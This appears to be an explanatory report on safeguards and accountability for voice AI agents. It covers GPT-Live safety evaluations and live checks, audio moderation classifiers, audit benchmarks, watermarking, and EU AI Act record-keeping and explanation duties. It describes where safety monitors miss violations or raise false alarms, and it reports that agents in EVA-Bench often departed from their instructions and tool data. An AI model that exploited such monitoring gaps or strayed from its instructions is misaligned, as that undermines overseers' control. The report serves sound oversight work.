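For most of its safety tests, OpenAI converted written prompts to speech and scored transcripts of the answers. The share of answers that were not unsafe was 0.99 for text and 1.0 for audio, so GPT-4o's training to refuse harmful requests carried over to clearly spoken ones. The tests are less informative about real calls because, as OpenAI acknowledges, synthetic prompts may lack the intonation, noise and overlapping voices of ordinary speech. OpenAI also saw anecdotal evidence that the model behaved less safely when the audio was poor, when there was background noise or echo, or when it was interrupted while speaking.

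### Live checks in GPT-Live

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) describes checks on the user's speech and the model's output during the conversation. If a check detects potentially unsafe content, the system can steer the model towards a safer answer, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show support resources on screen. In higher-risk cases, it can end the conversation.

These options make a quick but uncertain check more useful. Ending a call because of a false alarm is a serious failure, especially if the caller is in distress. Steering the model towards a more careful answer does much less harm if the alarm is false, so the system can do it on weaker evidence.

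The card reports two evaluations of the model's answers. One uses recordings from users who agreed to share them, and the other uses prompts that OpenAI wrote from its safety policies and converted to speech. Each cell below shows the score for Advanced Voice Mode, then the score for the corresponding GPT-Live model. Higher is better.

| Category | User prompts, GPT-Live-1 | User prompts, mini | Synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts, mini |
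|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
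| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Hate | Not tested | Not tested | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Gore | Not tested | Not tested | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |

GPT-Live-1 improved most clearly on illicit behaviour, scoring 0.97 on user prompts compared with 0.74 for its predecessor. But the comparison somewhat favours the new models because OpenAI built the user-prompt test around cases that Advanced Voice Mode handled poorly. A different model would tend to do better on those cases even if it were no safer overall. OpenAI also warns that neither test measures how often the models fail in ordinary use.

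The score for emotional reliance, which concerns unhealthy dependence on the AI, fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on user prompts. OpenAI says the drop is not statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out a real decline, and the card gives no sample size. In a simple test that treats the two scores as independent samples, a drop this large would be significant only with about 270 or more prompts per model.

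On synthetic prompts, the score for the same category rose from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI notes that real conversations are often more ambiguous, have a longer history, and include persistent attempts to steer the model. Dependence on an AI probably develops over many exchanges, so a model could handle a single clear prompt well and still respond badly to a user who has been talking to it for an hour.

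The user-prompt test may also not give the model the users' audio. OpenAI writes that it transcribes the audio, generates the model's response, and evaluates it, but doesn't specify whether the model receives the transcript or the recording. If the model receives the transcript, the test can't show whether GPT-Live responds safely to a user who says "I'm fine" while crying. The synthetic test uses audio input, but a speech synthesiser produces the voices.

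Neither test measures how well the live checks work. The card doesn't report how many unsafe utterances they miss, how many harmless conversations they interrupt, or how much speech a user hears before the checks act. OpenAI's testers also probed the models with the system-level safeguards switched off, which helps find weaknesses in the models but doesn't measure how well the safeguards work.

### Classifiers that process the sound

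A classifier that works directly on audio can respond to a threatening tone as well as to threatening words. The game platform Roblox developed one to moderate voice chat between players. Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) explains that judging an utterance depends on its words, volume and tone.

The first public version of Roblox's voice safety classifier, from 2024, was trained on about 2,400 hours of English speech that another system had labelled automatically. The third version, released in June 2026, was trained on 250,000 hours of automatically labelled speech and 29,000 hours labelled by people, according to *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026). It covers 30 languages and eight kinds of violation, including harassment, sexual content and requests for personal information.

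The classifier finds 61% of violations when its threshold is set so that 1% of harmless clips trigger a false alarm. This is an average weighted by each language's use on Roblox, and results vary widely by language. Roblox reports the following figures from its internal test sets at the same false-alarm rate.

| Language | Share of violations found | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
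| Polish | 75.2% | 94.9% |
| English | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| Spanish | 59.7% | 68.7% |
| Russian | 37.7% | 88.8% |
| Greek | 29.7% | 67.3% |
| Czech | 29.5% | 67.1% |

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common violations are. About 3% of the test clips contained a violation, calculated from the English figures. A well-behaved clinic agent should produce far fewer, so most alarms would be false. If the agent speaks for five minutes in a ten-minute call, it produces 20 clips of 15 seconds. With a 1% false-alarm rate for each clip and independent errors, about 18% of harmless calls would trigger at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰). Ending the call at every alarm would be unacceptable. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the classifier already misses a third of violations in English and would then miss more.

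Roblox designed its classifier for clips of up to 15 seconds, which hold about 37 words at 150 words a minute. Shorter clips would allow a faster response, but Roblox doesn't report how accuracy changes with clip length. Its moderation system starts with warnings and takes stronger action if the behaviour continues, so it doesn't need to stop a sentence halfway. After Roblox introduced the first version of the classifier together with these warnings, abuse reports per hour of speech fell by more than 50% in the United States. This suggests that warning people helps, but a warning wouldn't have the same effect on a voice model. Roblox also trained the classifier on players' voices, not synthetic ones.

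Classifiers that work on sound can detect abusive language in more languages than text classifiers can, though not necessarily more accurately. In *MuTox*, Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) built a classifier at Meta from labelled speech in 30 languages. It performed about as well as trainable text classifiers while covering more than ten times as many languages. For the clinic, such a classifier could be most useful with callers whose language the speech recogniser handles badly.

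The case for audio is stronger when the danger lies in who seems to be speaking, or in sounds that aren't words. Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, describe a system with two parts that run at the same time. One part examines the sound for cues such as a child's voice, a celebrity's voice, a scream or a gunshot. The other transcribes the speech and checks the text for problems such as fraud or sexual content. Written rules then combine the scores:

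block if s(child's voice) ≥ τ₁ and c(sexual content) ≥ τ₂

Here s is a score from the sound, c is a score from the transcript, and the operator chooses the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂. The rule catches combinations of sound and words that checking either one alone would miss. It also records the scores, so a reviewer can see which ones led to the decision.

Kang and colleagues tested AudioGuard on their own collection of more than 10,000 recordings and on four collections by other researchers. An answer counted as correct only if both the sound and the content labels were right. AudioGuard averaged 0.871 across all the tests, compared with 0.740 for Gemini 3 acting as a judge.

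Most of AudioGuard's advantage over Gemini 3 came from the researchers' own collection. AudioGuard scored 0.832 on that collection's speech recordings and Gemini 3 scored 0.357, but averaged over the four outside collections, they scored 0.876 and 0.836. The researchers had deliberately kept unsafe recordings that ordinary transcript moderation failed to flag, so their results show that such cases exist, but not how often they occur in ordinary calls.

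The reported scores are also inconsistent. On one set of recordings, the complete system scored 0.890, while its sound part scored 0.790 when tested alone. If a correct answer requires the right sound label, the complete system shouldn't score higher than that part. This is a reason for caution about the exact figures, but it probably doesn't fully explain the large gap on the researchers' own speech recordings.

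AudioGuard took an average of 1.4 seconds per recording, and Gemini 3 took 3.2. The researchers ran AudioGuard on their own graphics processor but reached Gemini 3 over the internet, so the times aren't quite comparable. In 1.4 seconds, an agent can say three or four more words after the end of the clip. At this speed, AudioGuard is better suited to checking a recording before it plays, or to ending a conversation that has become unsafe, than to removing a single phrase.

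### Checking names, codes and amounts after the call

After the call, a checker has time to examine every word. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that includes listening to the agent's speech. In tests by researchers at the software company ServiceNow, simulated callers spoke to 12 voice agents, three of them speech-to-speech models, about airline bookings, healthcare staffing and IT support. Each agent attempted all 213 scenarios five times.

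The speech check uses an audio-language model as a judge. For a cascade, the judge compares the recording with the text that the speech synthesiser was supposed to read. A speech-to-speech agent has no such text, so the judge checks whether the agent correctly said the important details from the caller's speech and the tools' results. If the clinic's booking system returns the confirmation code AB7K42 and the agent says "AB7K4", the judge can find the error without a transcript of the agent's speech.

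The table shows all three speech-to-speech agents and two of the seven cascades. The faithfulness score measures whether the agent kept to its instructions, the company's policies and the information from its tools. To pass a trial, an agent had to complete the task correctly and meet the thresholds for both faithfulness and spoken details.

| Agent | Spoken details | Faithfulness | Trials passed | Estimated chance of passing all five trials |
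|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 0.996 | 0.360 | 46.7% | 28.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 0.995 | 0.238 | 29.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-Realtime-mini | 0.977 | 0.125 | 16.3% | 5.9% |
| Cascade with GPT-5.4 | 0.989 | 0.754 | 50.4% | 21.7% |
| Cascade with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.913 | 0.546 | 20.5% | 3.3% |

The first column doesn't show that speech-to-speech agents pronounce details better than cascades, because the judge checked the cascades' entire text but only the important details in the others. Most errors, in every kind of agent, involved codes that mix letters and digits. Many calls can contain an error even when the average score is high. If 0.977 is roughly the share of replies without an error, and errors are independent, about 21% of calls with ten replies would contain at least one (1 − 0.977¹⁰).

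For the speech-to-speech agents, faithfulness was the larger problem. GPT-Realtime-1.5 pronounced nearly every detail correctly, but often departed from its instructions or the information it had. An agent that clearly reads out the wrong fee would pass the audio check and fail the faithfulness check. Bogavelli and colleagues checked these agents' faithfulness on an external transcript, so their method uses audio to catch pronunciation errors and text to catch faithfulness errors.

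The researchers tested the audio judge's reliability by comparing its ratings with those of human linguists. Cohen's kappa was 0.777 between the judge and the linguists (95% confidence interval 0.704 to 0.835) and 0.754 between two linguists (0.685 to 0.817). The intervals overlap heavily, so the judge agreed with the linguists about as well as they agreed with each other. The judge may still share their errors. For example, if a code is hard to hear, two linguists and the judge could all accept the same wrong letter.

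A clinic could use such a judge to select calls for people to review, but would first need to test it on its own recordings. Human reviewers found the simulated callers realistic enough in a sample of 50 airline conversations, but the callers were synthetic voices following scripts with fixed goals. The study also predates GPT-Live-1, and its timing measures depend on the conversation having identifiable turns.

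### Watermarks and the origin of a recording

A patient might later present a recording in which the clinic's agent appears to recommend eight tablets. Before investigating the advice, the clinic would want to check whether the agent's model generated the voice.

Since 31 July 2026, OpenAI has added SynthID watermarks to supported audio from GPT-Live, both in ChatGPT and in the API. Google DeepMind's SynthID embeds a signal in the sound that software can detect. OpenAI offers a public tool that checks audio files for the watermark and an API that lets companies build the check into their own systems.

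If the tool detects the watermark, the recording probably contains speech generated with OpenAI's technology. Many other companies use the same models, so the watermark doesn't connect the recording to the clinic. It also doesn't show that the words are in their original order, since someone could cut "eight" from one sentence and "tablets" from another, and both pieces might still carry the watermark. The clinic has to compare the patient's recording with its own to establish what the agent said in a particular call.

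The absence of a watermark is weaker evidence. The voice could come from a person or another company's model, or the recording could be OpenAI audio that the system doesn't support. The signal might also have been lost when the patient recorded the call through a loudspeaker. OpenAI's announcement gives no detection rates for phone lines or re-recorded audio, so a negative result doesn't prove to a clinic that a recording is fake.

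## What records and explanations does the law require?

The EU's AI Act requires event logs for some voice agents, a notice to callers for nearly all of them, and an explanation for people affected by certain decisions. It does not require a company to keep transcripts of calls. Other laws require recordings in particular industries, and privacy law limits how much a company may record.

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers or deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked, defines a provider as one who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. A clinic that buys a finished phone agent is a deployer. If it builds an agent around a rented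 voice model and runs it under its own name, it is probably also the agent's provider.

The logging duties cover only high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives credit assessment as an example, and the list also includes sorting emergency patients by urgency. A lender's agent that decides who gets a loan is therefore high-risk, but an agent that only moves appointments probably isn't.

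These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them.

| Duty | Whom it binds | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic event logging (Article 12) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Keep logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Same dates |
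| Tell people they are dealing with AI (Article 50(1)) | Providers of systems that interact with people | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic audio (Article 50(2)) | Providers of systems that generate it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Tell people about emotion recognition (Article 50(3)) | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Explain individual decisions (Article 86) | Deployers of most Annex III systems | 2 August 2026, but possibly without effect until December 2027 |

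The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems that are already in use when the new dates arrive, unless their design changes significantly later. (Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.) A lender could therefore launch a voice agent in 2026 and still have no logging duty under the Act in 2028. The exemption may not last long, because voice models change quickly and replacing the model could count as a significant design change.

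### Event logs without a transcript

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release, and oversee its everyday use. The article lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

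The law has no such list for a lender's voice agent. On a narrow reading, the lender could log times, tool calls and errors without keeping any audio or text.

That reading fits poorly with the purpose of the logs. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests logging each run of the model, partly to find inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. A speech-to-speech model's input is sound, so a log without audio or speech tokens would often be useless for finding such inputs.

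*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough when people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks. It attributes many serious failures to breakdowns in delegation, human oversight or the repair of misunderstandings. On a phone call, for example, a caller might correct her income and the agent might keep using the old figure. A recording would contain that exchange, but a list of separate events might not. The argument is persuasive as engineering, but a court could decide that Article 12 requires less.

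activeMind.legal's *Article 19* requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires the same of deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, so a lender that rents a voice model would not have to keep speech tokens or hidden states that never leave the model company's servers. OpenAI stores GPT-Live recordings for only 30 days, so a lender that treats them as part of its log needs its own copies to meet the six-month duty.

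Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the six-month minimum. Banks and other financial institutions that must keep records under EU financial law have to store the logs with those records.

### What callers must be told

A clinic's booking agent and a lender's agent must both tell callers that they are speaking to an AI system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) recommend a spoken statement at the start of a call, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant." A distinctive tone can support the statement but cannot replace it. One notice is usually enough, but the Commission says riskier settings, such as health or financial advice, are likely to need reminders. The agent must also say that it is an AI system when a caller asks, and an agent that phones people on someone's behalf should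 say whom it represents.

Although the guidelines are not binding, a company that breaks the duty itself can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for smaller companies). Companies therefore have good reason to keep evidence that the caller heard the notice, even though Article 50 does not mention recordings.

The duty to mark synthetic audio concerns signals that software can detect, such as the watermarks OpenAI adds to GPT-Live's speech. The Commission allows a possible exemption for content that people consume immediately and nobody records, if marking is technically infeasible and the audience knows the content is artificial. A live phone call might qualify, but only if nobody records it, so a company that starts recording its calls to make them auditable could lose the exemption.

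The marking rules also require a mark on AI-generated summaries but not on AI-generated transcripts, because the Commission reasons that transcription does not change the meaning of what people said. This assumes that the transcript is accurate. If a speech recogniser turns "wifi" into "wife", the meaning changes, but the text still looks like a plain record of the call.

### When a recording is compulsory

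EU investment law goes further than the AI Act by requiring audio recordings. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, firms must record phone calls that relate to client orders or to trading on their own account. This includes calls meant to lead to a transaction, even if they did not. Firms must tell clients in advance that they are recording, provide a copy on request, and keep the recording for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks. The detailed rules require a format that people can replay and copy but cannot alter.

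A firm can meet this duty with a recording alone, even if the agent generated no text, but not with a transcript alone. If a client tells a voice agent to sell 200 shares and later says he asked for 100, the firm needs the recording to check what he said.

Besides keeping the recording, the firm must document the order in prescribed fields, including its time, price and quantity, and periodically check its recorded calls. If the agent advises an ordinary investor, the firm must also provide a statement of how the advice suits that person's needs and circumstances. For example, if the agent recommended a bond fund without saying why it suited the investor, the recording cannot provide that explanation.

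### Limits on recording and voice data

The AI Act leaves EU privacy law in force, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so a company cannot solve the problem by recording everything. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for recording callers, may collect only what its purpose requires, and must delete the recording once it is no longer needed. National law can be stricter. In Germany, recording someone's private speech without authority is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison, so a German clinic would normally ask patients for consent before recording them.

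The GDPR sets stricter conditions for processing a voice to establish who is speaking. These conditions apply to voiceprints, which are numerical profiles that software uses to recognise speakers, but not to ordinary recordings. A bank that wants to identify customers by voiceprint will usually need their explicit consent, separate from any consent to the recording.

The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly, as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, whether or not the data identify anyone. A lender that runs a classifier on callers' voices to detect anger probably operates an emotion recognition system and has to tell callers. It is less clear whether a speech-to-speech model that merely responds to an angry tone counts as one, since the definition of emotion recognition depends on the system's purpose.

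Companies face a different risk in California, where the state's privacy law requires the consent of everyone on a confidential call. In August 2025, in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a federal court there allowed a customer to pursue wiretapping claims against the company that supplied the AI voice agent that took her pizza order, rather than against the restaurant. The court reasoned that ConverseNow was more than a tool of the restaurant because it could allegedly use the calls to improve its own products. At this early stage, the court assumed the customer's allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that ConverseNow broke the law.

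The ruling still matters to companies that rent voice agents. A caller who agrees to let the clinic record a call has not necessarily agreed to let the clinic's supplier train a model on the recording. A contract that bars the supplier from using the calls for its own purposes would reduce this risk, but it could also leave the supplier with less evidence when someone later asks why the agent made a mistake.

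### A loan refused by voice

Suppose a woman phones a lender and asks to borrow €5,000. The lender's AI agent, which generates no text, asks about her income, looks up her credit record and says, "I'm sorry, we can't offer you this loan." She asks the lender for an explanation. The table shows what the lender could produce if it had kept good records.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What remains open |
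|---|---|---|
| Recording | What she said, what the agent said, and how | Which of her answers affected the decision |
| Tool calls and results | The figures the agent sent, the credit record it received, and whether another system made the decision | How the agent weighed the figures, if it decided by itself |
| Model version and instructions | Which model handled the call and which lending rules it had | Whether the agent followed those rules |
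| External transcript | A readable account of the conversation | Any errors by the recogniser, and the reason for the refusal |

Suppose she says in the recording that she earns €2,400 a month, but the agent's command to the lender's software contains €1,400. The lender has found an error but has not yet established why she was refused, because it might have refused her at €2,400 too, for example over a missed payment.

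The explanation the lender can give next depends on which system made the decision. Suppose the agent passed the figures to a scoring program that refuses any loan with repayments above 30% of income. Repayments of €450 are 32% of the recorded income of €1,400, but only 19% of the correct income of €2,400. The lender can tell her that it refused the loan because of the repayment limit, that it had recorded her income incorrectly, and that the correct figure passes this test. She can check and challenge that explanation.

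If the voice model made the decision itself, there may be no such rule to report. The lender could rerun the call repeatedly with the correct income and count the refusals. If the refusal rate fell from 80% to 10%, that would be strong evidence that income matters to the model, but it would not establish why the model refused her on that occasion. It also would not rule out that her accent influenced the decision, which the lender would have to test with paired recordings. Asking the model for its reason afterwards would not establish why it refused her either, because the answer would come from a new run.

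The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The law does not require a full account of the model's computation, but according to *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. By that standard, the recording, the command and the model's version number would not be enough without the reason that connects them to the refusal.

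It is unclear whether the woman could use Article 86 before December 2027. The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 86. She could argue that Annex III already lists credit assessment. The lender could reply that no system on the list is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the practical effect of Article 86 may be limited because the GDPR contains an equivalent right. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a woman who was denied a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the company had to explain, in a form she could understand, which of her personal data it had used and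 how. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but showing her how different data would have changed the result might be.

That last suggestion works better for the scoring program in the example than for the voice model. A lender can calculate exactly how a different income would change a fixed rule's result, but can only estimate how it would change the probability of refusal by a voice model.

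The EU's new consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives consumers additional, more specific rights when a lender assesses their creditworthiness by automated means. They can ask for a clear explanation, put their case to a person and request a review. In the United States, a federal rule called Regulation B entitles people who are refused credit to the specific main reasons. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

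Under these rules, the adequacy of an explanation does not depend on a transcript. The safest design for a lender is probably to let the voice agent collect information and leave the decision to a system with documented criteria. The lender could then give a reason for its decision, but it would still have to check that the agent had passed on the right figures.

### Text for people who cannot use audio

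If the refused applicant were deaf, she could not follow the conversation or the explanation from a recording. According to the Commission's guidelines, the notice that she is dealing with AI must be accessible to people with disabilities. Article 50 refers to existing accessibility laws, such as the European Accessibility Act, rather than setting its own standard. That law has applied since June 2025 and covers consumer banking, including consumer loans. It requires companies to provide information about how a service works through more than one sense.

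A deaf customer who wants to apply for the loan needs live text, or another way to apply that works equally well. A transcript after the call would not be enough. The lender can add live captions with a separate speech recogniser, even if its voice model generates no text. If the recogniser often mistranscribes a customer's speech, a typed channel may work better.

Reviewers need text too. Some are deaf, and others don't understand the caller's language but can use a tool to translate the text. Text also makes large reviews possible. Listening to 600 ten-minute calls takes 100 hours, but software can search their transcripts in seconds for every mention of a fee.

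The Omnibus partly addresses this need by allowing public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, to obtain, "in accessible language and machine-readable format", documentation that companies or regulators hold under the AI Act. But the power covers only information that someone has already created or kept, so it does not clearly oblige a lender to transcribe its calls. A sound file is also machine-readable, even if the person investigating the complaint cannot hear it.
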